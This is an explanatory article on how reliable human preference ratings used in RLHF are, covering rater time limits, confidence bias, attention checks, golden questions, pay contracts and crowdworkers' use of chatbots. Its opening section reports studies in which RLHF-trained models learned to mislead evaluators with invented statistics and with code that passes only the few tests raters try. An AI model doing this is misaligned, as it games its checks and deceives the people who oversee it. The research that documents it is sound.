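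| Reading, 3 minutes | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, 3 minutes | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, 10 minutes | Passing two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

In one version, people were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF. Random guessing would have produced errors only 50% of the time, so random mistakes cannot explain the result. The model's arguments were leading people to wrong answers.

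Lack of effort does not explain the increase in mistakes either. People on the reading task used the full three minutes whether they were judging the model from before or after RLHF. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes.

The evaluators' comments and the answers themselves show how RLHF changed the models. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which was easy to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The programming model learned to write code that passed all three to five tests a student typically tried but failed others. Its code was also harder to read, so students relied more on those tests.

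The rewards used to train the models came from several sources, so the models' tendency to mislead people can't simply be attributed to hurried labels. One reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments without a time limit. Another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, often in about a minute. The programming reward used no human labels. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. When they instead rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

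The programming experiment shows most clearly how a quick check can distort training. A reward that imitates a two-test check teaches a model to pass two tests. A human rater with ten minutes can create the same incentive, because the rater won't penalize faults that take longer than that to find.

Wen and colleagues gave evaluators the same time before and after RLHF, so their results cannot show how many errors a longer limit would have caught. Their evaluators also judged whether a single answer was correct, rather than choosing between two responses. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2023, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current systems. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves raters less to correct, but a brief check would miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

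### Why a confident answer gets a better rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied one of these cues directly. They asked several language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to respond authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers on Prolific scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5. A second group marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers estimated the true error rates by checking 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

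The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' error reports would have penalized the more accurate style.

Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This may be partly justified, because good answers can also sound more confident. Complexity was a less misleading cue. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex responses, but the crowdworkers did not.

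In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 responses, and a separate group scored the responses for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and details that contradicted the material in the request, lowered it much less. Factual errors also take more work to spot than refusals, and raters agreed less about them (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

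These crowdworkers were paying attention. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that belonged to a different request, and the raters scored them lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time. The raters also marked these responses as less factual, even though a statement's truth does not depend on which question was asked. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression of a response, which then affects their other judgments.

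The experiment shows that people rely on a confident tone even when they pass an attention check. It did not test time limits, so it cannot show that haste increases this reliance. A shorter limit probably would increase it for facts that raters have to look up, since they would have less evidence besides the wording.

Length and flattery are similar cues. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were long or agreed with the user. They also describe a model that learned to write longer, lower-quality answers after researchers trained it with a reward model based on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

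### When a time limit helps

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena and colleagues found that limiting crowdworkers' time could improve their judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search query.

One possible reason is that a time limit keeps people on the task. In Mao and colleagues' planet search, workers paid by the hour were inactive 15% of the time, and a timer might have prevented some of that. The task also matters, because a reader can often tell from a title and a few sentences whether a document is about the right subject, and reading more may add little.

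Some preference labels resemble this, because a rater can quickly see that one response is in the wrong language, ignores the question or has a rude tone. Others depend on facts or calculations that the rater can't check if the limit is too short. A single limit for both kinds of comparison will be generous for some and too short for others. Stackhouse complained that the timing of his tasks seemed random, which suggests that Appen's limits did not track how long each task would take.

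A vendor could allow more time for comparisons with more factual claims, or let raters mark a response as unchecked. As Stackhouse described Appen's rules, raters who didn't want to guess had to hand back the task and risk a lockout. He said most rated as accurately as they could in the time they had. Their labels look the same as those from raters who checked everything.

### What completion time can show

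Vendors can record how long each rating takes, but a fast rating may come from an easy comparison rather than carelessness. Psychologists explain some fast choices this way, since people often decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use this pattern to train better reward models. Ordinary preference labels don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer over another. If faster choices reflect stronger preferences, a developer could estimate that strength from the time taken, without asking raters anything more.

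Kaufmann and colleagues tested the idea on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters compared about 10,000 pairs of responses. Each pair received four ratings, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. Nobody can observe the true strength of a preference, so the researchers used agreement among the four raters as a substitute. They counted a preference as strong when all four raters clearly preferred the same response.

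The time raters took was only very weakly related to agreement. For the median rater, the correlation was −0.08, where −1 would mean that faster ratings always went with stronger agreement and 0 would mean no relationship. Across all raters together, it was −0.05. Time was much more strongly correlated with text length (median 0.47), as one would expect if raters were reading at least part of each text.

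Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times didn't improve their reward model. They ranked each rater's comparisons by speed, within groups of similar length, and trained the model to treat faster choices as stronger preferences. It scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, about the same as a model trained on comparisons ranked at random (47.7%) and below an ordinary reward model that ignored preference strength (52.6%). The method scored 55.6% when it used agreement among raters instead of response time.

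The relationship may be stronger than the recorded times show. Those times included more than choosing the better response, because MultiPref raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justify their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues think time could be more informative in a simpler task where raters only click on the better response.

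To a vendor, a fast rating could mean a short text, an easy choice, an experienced rater or a guess, while a slow one could mean close reading, a difficult comparison or an interruption. The student evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent longer on the programs that fooled them most, so even real effort doesn't guarantee a better judgment.

Very short times are more informative. Someone who rates two 250-word responses in 20 seconds would have to read 1,500 words a minute to finish both. The rater may have spotted a decisive fault in the first line, but a long series of such ratings probably means that the rater is skimming, guessing or copying a language model's choice.

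A time limit makes records of rating time harder to interpret. People on Wen and colleagues' reading task used all three minutes for both models, so their times could not distinguish easy arguments from difficult ones. Raters who know that a vendor monitors speed may also pace themselves to match its target. Someone who decides in 20 seconds can wait before submitting, and someone who needs ten minutes may stop after three, so both would look typical in the records.

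### Could strain shift many raters' judgments together?

Raters at one vendor may share not only a time limit but also the same workload, rules and kinds of disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain changes what raters prefer, and that raters under similar conditions may change in the same direction. They suspect that distressed raters favor responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation over ones that move sooner to practical advice.

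Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and report no direct evidence from preference raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see violent or abusive material. The same vendor may employ people for both this work and preference rating. At GlobalLogic, for example, one worker told Fraizer that she helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content. Nobody has shown that strain from this work affects preference labels.

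The proposal includes a simple model of how much a shared shift could matter. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing a validating response by δ (delta), then:

share choosing the validating response = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share of raters who would choose the validating response without strain. Suppose p₀ is 50%, and strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the validating response in those labels by 15 percentage points. The overall share then rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels from the same workforce doesn't remove this difference, because strain shifts the average itself.

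In the Bradley–Terry model, a change from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two responses' scores. Reinforcement learning can magnify this, depending on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In an idealized version of the training, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing the validating response by 1.13 when the penalty strength is 1, and by 3.3 when it is 0.1. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or δ.

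Similar working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters in groups of 200 give one rating each, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their ratings are about as informative as those of 48 independent people, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure precisely but doesn't change its size.

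Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing this would require a vendor's records of who rated what and when. Outsiders could test other predictions by examining the models. If their hypothesis is right, the validating style should appear mainly in answers about grief, abuse or loneliness. A general effort to make a chatbot friendly should also affect answers to neutral questions.

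The planned pilot would compare three stages of training of one openly available model, using 200 prompts and five responses to each, to test whether its measures of language that validates the user work. It could not trace differences between the stages to the raters' state, partly because another language model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for some of the training. Linking validating language to strain on raters would require either vendors' records or an experiment in which people rate the same responses under calm and stressful conditions.

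## How do vendors check ratings that have no right answer?

Vendors can tell little about a rater's care from completion times, so they also check the ratings themselves. They plant test items, compare raters with each other, have senior raters review some of the work, and sometimes ask the same question twice. Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a cat by looking at it, but a preference label is harder to check because two careful people may prefer different responses.

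Liu and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer, a public preference dataset, with two responses to a prompt about the history of the bed. Both start with simple platforms, move on to medieval canopy beds and end with mass production, but only one mentions Egypt and Greece. Two people could read both responses closely and still prefer different ones.

Such disagreement is common in subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites chance-corrected agreement of only 0.27 in a well-known dataset of emotions in text and 0.46 in a well-known dataset of hate speech. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) discusses communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between random variation, which always occurs when people label things, and systematic disagreement, which depends on the material or the people. A vendor would like to remove the random variation and keep the systematic differences,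 but can't tell from a single mismatch between two raters which kind it is.

Developers also can't trace a trained model's faults to one careless rater, because they pool labels from many raters and often add ratings made by AI.

### Attention checks

An attention check is a question that anyone paying attention should get right. For *I understand your perspective* (2026), 40 people read online posts, each with one reply by a person and one by a language model, and chose the reply more likely to change the poster's mind. The survey platform required two simple attention checks, and the researchers excluded everyone who failed.

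Two checks don't catch many careless raters. If each has two possible answers, someone who guesses passes both a quarter of the time. Someone who pays attention to 60% of the items and guesses on the rest passes both 64% of the time. Passing is also weak evidence of good judgment. The *STATe-of-Thoughts* raters had all passed their checks, but they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

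*Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether language models favor their own answers when grading, used checks closer to the real task. The researchers altered some responses so that they deserved a low score on a particular quality. Raters who repeatedly missed the problem lost the job, and other raters redid their work. A rater has to read the response to pass a check like this, but can still pass while missing subtler faults.

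### Golden questions

Golden questions test raters on the judgment they are paid to make. Liu and colleagues argue that a good golden question needs a near-certain answer and should look like every other item. The vendor learns nothing from a rater's choice if careful people split evenly on the question. Raters who can recognize a golden question can concentrate on it and rush the rest.

Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find candidate questions, keeping the comparisons where its predicted probability is closest to 0 or 1. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time for the 10% of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities. They suggest having experts filter the candidates and using between a few dozen and a hundred questions.

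Raters can share the answers to golden questions if the set is small. If a vendor has 50 golden questions and gives 20 of them to each of 1,000 raters, each golden question appears 400 times on average, while an ordinary comparison may appear only once or twice. Raters who compare the questions they were given could soon pick out the repeated ones.

Some researchers have adapted golden questions to more subjective tasks by accepting a range of answers. For *ARBEE* (2018), crowdworkers judged the emotions that people in video clips expressed with their bodies. The researchers chose nine control clips on which a small trusted group had strongly agreed, then widened the range of acceptable answers by hand so that honest participants would not fail. They acknowledged that this lenient test missed many poor raters, and combined it with other checks.

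### How often does a test misjudge a rater?

The commitment level η, the share of items a rater judges with care instead of flipping a coin, makes it possible to calculate how often a golden-question test is wrong. If careful people answer a golden question correctly with probability a, a rater's chance in the model by Liu and colleagues is:

P(correct) = η × a + (1 − η) × 0.5

Suppose careful people get the golden questions right 95% of the time. A rater with η = 0.6 is then right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of the time. Over 20 questions, a fully careful rater averages 19 correct answers and the less careful rater averages 15.4. The less careful rater's score has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so luck can bring it close to a careful rater's. The table shows how often each rater would be misjudged at different pass marks.

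| Pass mark | Careful rater fails | Rater with η = 0.6 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 out of 20 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 17 out of 20 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 18 out of 20 | 7.5% | 13% |
| 19 out of 20 | 26% | 4% |
| 52 out of 60 | 0.3% | 5% |

At a pass mark of 17, the test rarely fails a careful rater, but someone who guesses on 40% of the items passes almost a third of the time. Raising the mark to 19 catches most of these guessers but also fails a quarter of careful raters. A vendor can reduce both errors only by asking more questions, which costs money because raters are also paid for the test items. Even the short test catches people who guess on every item, since they reach 17 only about once in 800 attempts.

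Many careless raters probably skim instead of flipping coins. They notice large differences between responses and miss small ones. Liu and colleagues describe a second model that fits this behavior better, in which carelessness shrinks the gap between the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r_A − r_B)))

Here θ (theta) is 1 for a careful rater and 0 for one who chooses at random. When the gap is 6, a careful rater picks the better response 99.8% of the time, and a skimmer with θ = 0.5 does so 95% of the time. When the gap is 1, the figures are 73% and 62%. If all 20 golden questions had a gap of 6, the skimmer would reach the pass mark of 17 about 99% of the time. Golden questions have large gaps by design, so they catch guessers much more reliably than skimmers.

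### Disguised and openly marked questions

Liu and colleagues compared disguised golden questions with openly marked ones in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person saw nine prompts, each with two responses, and chose the safer response. Two of the nine were golden questions, and everyone who answered both correctly received a bonus worth half the basic payment. The golden questions looked like the rest for 45 people, while the other 45 saw them with an added sentence that called them attention checks and said which response to select.

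The researchers then looked at accuracy on the seven ordinary questions, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly marked | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Disguised questions separated the more accurate raters from the less accurate ones somewhat better, but only by four percentage points. With 45 people per group answering seven ordinary questions each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

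There is also good reason to expect marked questions to work less well, because they test whether a rater follows an instruction. In the paper's example, a prompt asks how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media, and an added sentence tells the rater to select the response that explains how. A rater who judged both responses carefully but missed that sentence would fail.

The task was to apply a safety rule, so it had clearer answers than most preference comparisons. Golden questions would be harder to find for a project where raters judge which of two good answers has the nicer style.

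### Comparing raters with each other or with a reviewer

Golden questions cover only a few selected items. A vendor can check any item by comparing the rater's label with another person's, such as a second rater or a senior reviewer. Liu and colleagues derive how often a rater and a reviewer would agree:

P(agree) = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how closely the reviewer's preferences match those of a careful rater. For a single comparison, c = 4 × (p − 0.5) × (q − 0.5), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers response A and q is the chance that the reviewer does. The value of c is 1 if both always choose the same response, 0 if either is equally likely to choose A or B, and negative if they tend to choose opposite responses.

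If careful people, including the reviewer, prefer A 90% of the time, c is 0.64. A careful rater then agrees with the reviewer 82% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.6 agrees 69% of the time. If they prefer A only 60% of the time, c is 0.04, and the agreement rates are 52% and 51.2%. The reviewer would have to check tens of thousands of such comparisons to tell the two raters apart.

Liu and colleagues did a similar calculation for four real preference datasets, assuming a checker who knew exactly how the population would split on each comparison. For three of the datasets, this ideal checker needed 100 to 500 labels to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth had clearer comparisons and required far fewer. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a vendor would have to review several hundred labels per rater each week. Liu and colleagues point out that the vendor could then pay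 the reviewers to do the rating instead, and that someone would still have to check the reviewers.

OpenAI's projects use contractors to review other contractors' work and write feedback on it, according to an internal document described by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to another document. Much of the guidance that Cox quotes concerns signs that a contractor has used AI. That guidance does not show how many ratings the reviewers check or how they handle an honest difference of opinion.

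Reviews work better when raters are applying detailed guidelines. For *Play Favorites*, a more experienced and better trained team also scored 210 of the responses that the ordinary raters scored. Judged against this team's scores, the ordinary raters' accuracy was above 84% for every quality and averaged 91%. This is good evidence that the ordinary raters understood the guidelines, which is what the researchers needed. It would be weaker evidence about which responses people prefer.

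All three ordinary raters agreed 81% of the time. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most items deserve the same score. If three people each passed a random 90% of responses without reading them, all three would still agree 73% of the time. Measures that correct for chance can come out low on such data even when raters agree on nearly everything, so the researchers reported the raw figure as well.

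A rater may also disagree with a reviewer because of poor training. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of data workers said their employers regularly gave them tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Dismissing these workers for failing a review would not solve the problem, because their replacements would receive the same training.

Vendors do some of the checking with software that monitors and evaluates data workers. A report for the German development agency, GIZ (2026), based on more than 35 expert interviews, found that such systems can reduce costs for businesses but can also subject workers to intrusive monitoring and harsh discipline, and leave them uncertain.

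### Asking the same question twice

A vendor can avoid comparing people with each other by giving a rater the same comparison twice and seeing whether the answers match. Liu and colleagues propose this self-consistency check for preference labels in particular, because it works even if the rater has unusual tastes. The chance that the two answers match is:

P(match) = 0.5 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

δ (delta) is the share of carefully judged items on which the second answer is effectively random, since even careful people sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0.02, a careful rater gives matching answers 99% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.6 does so 79% of the time.

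The table compares this check with the others. The last column is an estimate of how many items a vendor would need to check to keep the chance of misjudging each of the two raters to about 5% or less.

| Check | Careful rater | Rater with η = 0.6 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions that careful people get right 95% of the time | 95% correct | 77% correct | 40 |
| Reviewer, careful people split 90 to 10 | 82% agree | 69% agree | 120 |
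| Reviewer, careful people split 75 to 25 | 63% agree | 58% agree | 1,000 |
| Reviewer, careful people split 60 to 40 | 52% agree | 51% agree | 42,000 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.02 | 99% match | 79% match | 20 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.2 | 90% match | 74% match | 60 |

Repeating items may be less efficient than it looks, because the result depends on δ, which a vendor would have to estimate. A fully careful rater with δ = 0.2 gives matching answers 90% of the time, and so does a rater with δ = 0 who guesses on a fifth of the items. Careful raters are most likely to change their minds when two responses are about equally good, so a vendor that repeats mostly close comparisons will underestimate their care. Raters may also remember their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

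The larger weakness is that a rater can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer response will give the same answer twice. So will someone who always clicks the left-hand response, unless the vendor swaps the positions. The model by Liu and colleagues doesn't cover these raters, because it assumes that careless answers are random. Choices copied from a language model could also pass if the model is consistent.

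One contractor's account shows why a vendor might combine several checks. The contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Repeated items would expose the random choices but not the sabotage, because someone who reliably picks the worst response is consistent. Golden questions would catch both, and would catch the sabotage faster, because a saboteur gets nearly every question wrong. The contractor doubted that the bad ratings made much difference, since so many other people rated responses too.

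### How a pass mark affects effort

Vendors can also use the results of these checks to decide how much to pay. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for effort that it cannot observe directly. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the company and the rater each want to maximize a simple quantity:

Company: μ(η) − w

Rater: G(w) − E(η)

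Here w is the payment, μ(η) is the value of the labels to the company, G(w) is how much the rater values the money, and E(η) is how burdensome the rater finds the effort. Ideally, the company would see η and pay the rater accordingly, but in practice it sees only how the rater did on n checked items. Liu and colleagues calculated how quickly the company's expected gain approaches the ideal as n increases.

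With an all-or-nothing bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. With linear pay, which rises steadily with the rater's measured quality, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Increasing the number of checked items from 100 to 400 would therefore divide the shortfall by about 2.3 under the bonus and by 4 under linear pay.

The bonus does worse because a rater who knows the pass mark has little reason to do much better than it requires. Suppose the rater needs 85% on golden questions that careful people get right 95% of the time. With 20 questions, lowering η from 1 to 0.85 reduces the rater's chance of a bonus from 98% to 80%. With 500 questions, the same rater still gets the bonus 99% of the time. The longer test measures effort more accurately, which also makes it safer for the rater to do just enough.

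The company can respond by raising the pass mark. Raters who do exactly what it wants will then score close to the mark and sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck. If they dislike this risk, the company must pay them more to accept the job. Adding questions reduces the risk only slowly, because raters keep adjusting their effort to stay just above the mark.

Earlier research was more favorable to bonuses. In 2023, Mira Frick and colleagues showed that the shortfall shrinks exponentially if a worker can choose from only a few fixed levels of effort, because the company then only has to tell these levels apart. Liu and colleagues let η take any value between 0 and 1, so a rater can always do slightly less, which is more realistic for attention.

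Linear pay sets no target score. Suppose a vendor pays 50 cents for each correct answer to 20 golden questions. A rater who lowers η by 0.1 gets 0.9 fewer answers right on average and so loses 45 cents, however careful the rater was to begin with. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than 1/n under any contract.

Linear pay gives the company less control over how careful the rater chooses to be, a drawback that Liu and colleagues discuss in the paper on golden questions. A pass mark can keep effort close to a chosen standard, so a developer that needs a minimum level of care may still prefer one.

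The difference between the two contracts matters only if raters dislike risk. Liu and colleagues show that linear pay reaches the ideal even with a single checked item when a rater cares only about average pay, because good and bad luck cancel out. But people who earn around $15 an hour and depend on the money probably dislike risk.

These results describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they don't show which contract is better for a test of 20 questions. They also assume that the company knows how much raters value money and dislike effort. The Prolific experiment used only a pass-or-fail bonus, so it did not compare the two forms of pay.

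### Do checks push raters toward the majority's answer?

A vendor that rewards raters for agreeing with others gives them a reason to choose what they expect most people to choose. Suppose that in every comparison, 70% of careful raters would prefer response A. The table shows how often different raters would agree with a randomly chosen careful rater.

| Rater | Agreement with another careful rater |
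|---|---|
| Always chooses what the majority would choose | 70% |
| Gives a sincere view, which matches the majority's 70% of the time | 58% |
| Flips a coin | 50% |
| Gives a sincere view, which always matches the minority's | 30% |

If a vendor ranked raters by how often they agreed with other raters, someone who guessed the majority's answer would rank first, and a careful rater with minority tastes would rank last, below someone who never reads the responses.

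*ARTICLE* (2024), a paper on measuring rater reliability, describes how a check for outliers could remove a perspective from political data. Suppose people from two countries label texts about a war between those countries, and most of the raters come from one of them. Raters from the other country will often disagree with the majority, so the check will remove them and their country's perspective. *Dealing with Disagreements* points out that people whose experience is most relevant to judging hate speech may be rare on general crowdwork platforms, so they are outvoted whenever a project settles disagreements by majority vote.

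There is little direct evidence of how often preference raters hide their views to pass a check. They have an incentive to do so, because they can lose work if a vendor thinks their ratings are poor. The 2011 experiment that paid Mechanical Turk workers for predicting each other's answers measured their accuracy and did not test whether they would misreport a preference.

Vendors can reduce the pressure by testing raters only on questions where nearly all careful people agree. A rater with unusual tastes should then pass, since those tastes rarely affect the answers to such questions. If a vendor uses a reward model to find these questions, however, it may miss some disagreement. The model's predictions can be very confident because nearly everyone in its training data agreed, even if a group missing from the data would choose differently. Having a varied group of people review the questions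 would help catch such cases.

*ARTICLE* proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. A rater from the smaller country in the war example could disagree with everyone else and still pass by judging similar texts the same way. But the check also accepts people who consistently use a bad shortcut. Peer prediction instead scores raters by how informative their answers are about other people's answers, and it can be designed not to reward following the majority.

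Instructions may also help. In a case study in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how people label data, researchers told raters that judging toxic language was subjective and that they expected disagreement. They hoped this would encourage raters to draw on their own experience. They also paid well and discarded answers that came too quickly, but accepted that some raters would still give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

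Researchers can also preserve disagreement after they collect the labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* trains a model to predict each rater's answers separately, and *Beyond Majority Voting* groups raters who tend to agree with each other. Both methods need sincere labels from raters in the minority, so they fail if the vendor's checks have already removed those raters or led them to answer like everyone else.

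## How many paid raters use language models?

Researchers have measured how often crowdworkers use language models to write summaries or answer surveys, but no one has published an estimate of how many preference labels raters copy from a model. Estimates for summaries and surveys range from about 1% to more than 80%, largely because the studies covered different tasks and platforms and counted different things. For example, the share of workers who have ever used a model can be many times larger than the share of answers that came from one.

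### Summaries of medical papers in 2023

About six months after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how many Mechanical Turk workers used language models. They paid workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract of about 400 words in 100 words. The instructions did not mention AI. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries.

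General-purpose detectors performed poorly on this kind of text. GPTZero, for example, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore built a classifier for this task and trained it on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote of the same abstracts. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were also new to it.

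The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written, so the estimate depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as machine-written, compared with 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 31% to 61% for the first estimate and from 20% to 45% for the second.

The researchers then checked the classifier against records of what the workers typed and pasted. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. This is a weak test, because even a classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would get all five right about 8% of the time. Pasting alone is weak evidence of language model use, since workers often pasted passages from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with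 the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of those, as one would expect if workers had pasted in a chatbot's answer.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar rate on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they gave the same task to 168 workers (161 in the final version of the paper). Three methods of turning the classifier's probabilities into a rate gave 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%, with confidence intervals between 26% and 43%. The classifier had no information about pasting, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasted text and 9% of the others.

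Later that month, the researchers repeated the task in an experiment on preventing such use. One group of about 80 workers received no request or restriction, so it provides another estimate of ordinary use. The classifier's estimate was 27.6%. Only 15.8% of the group admitted using ChatGPT, and only 10.9% left a clear trace, such as text from ChatGPT's interface or an implausibly fast answer. Self-reports evidently miss many users, since only 11 of the 31 workers who left a clear trace across all the experiment's groups admitted using ChatGPT.

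These rates date from ChatGPT's first year and are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so the rate for crowdwork in general could have been much lower even then.

### What workers report, and how platforms differ

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific participants for a paper published in 2025, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. About a quarter of the participants used one sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024).

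The 34% is the share of people who had ever used a model, whereas the similar Prolific estimate from 2023 is a share of answers. Four in ten participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. Someone who takes surveys at that rate could use a model once, answer hundreds of other surveys without it, and still be counted in the 34%.

Other estimates come from the text of survey answers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, report its estimate that AI generated roughly 30% of the open-ended answers in the later surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of language models in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. Some answers contained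 phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Xu and Malkin describe the 45% as the share of participants who copied or pasted text, which would make it an upper limit.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for copying the questions and pasting in text from elsewhere, pasting an answer to every open-ended question, or saying they had used AI.

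The Prolific figure represents four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure is too high to be due to chance, but its 49 participants may not all have been independent. About 41% of them had closely related internet addresses, which could mean some were working together or one person controlled several accounts.

Workers' own reports show the same difference between platforms. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers at two different times and found no change between the two. But Mechanical Turk workers reported using generative AI much more often than workers on Prolific or Clickworker, another crowdwork platform. These rates may not hold for vendors' raters.

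### What ChatGPT histories show

The largest study so far, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), used ChatGPT histories and records of completed studies shared by 408 Prolific workers. These workers all used ChatGPT at least once a week, and together they had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

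The researchers looked for messages that a worker had sent to ChatGPT while a study was open. They found at least one during 12,564 submissions, or 1.8% of the total. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied all or part of an answer in these exchanges. The lead author classified 100 submissions by hand, and 88 of those classifications matched the model's.

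| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who ever had ChatGPT's help with an answer | 68.4% |
| Workers who had its help on at least 2% of their submissions | 13.5% |
| Submissions in which ChatGPT helped with an answer | 1.00% |
| Submissions in which it supplied a choice, rating or exact answer | 0.52% |

The first and third rows describe the same people, but one figure is 68 times the other. These workers made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. At that volume, a worker who used ChatGPT for an average of one in every thousand submissions would have an 83% chance of having used it at least once.

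The 21 workers who used ChatGPT most, 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues' figures imply that even these workers used it for only about 5.5% of their submissions.

The 1% could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group was a regular ChatGPT user. It could also be too low, because 76.5% of the workers also used other chatbots more than once a month and the researchers did not collect those histories. People who rely heavily on ChatGPT for paid work may also be less willing to share their chats. About 27% of eligible workers shared theirs. They did so for an earlier study on another subject and did not know that anyone would compare the chats with their Prolific records. Those who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't.

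Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Other respondents reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. Some lists included a statement about using AI, so the researchers could compare the average counts to estimate the share of people it applied to, without learning anyone's individual answer. This method gave an estimate of 14.2%, which was not significantly different from the 11.3% who said so directly.

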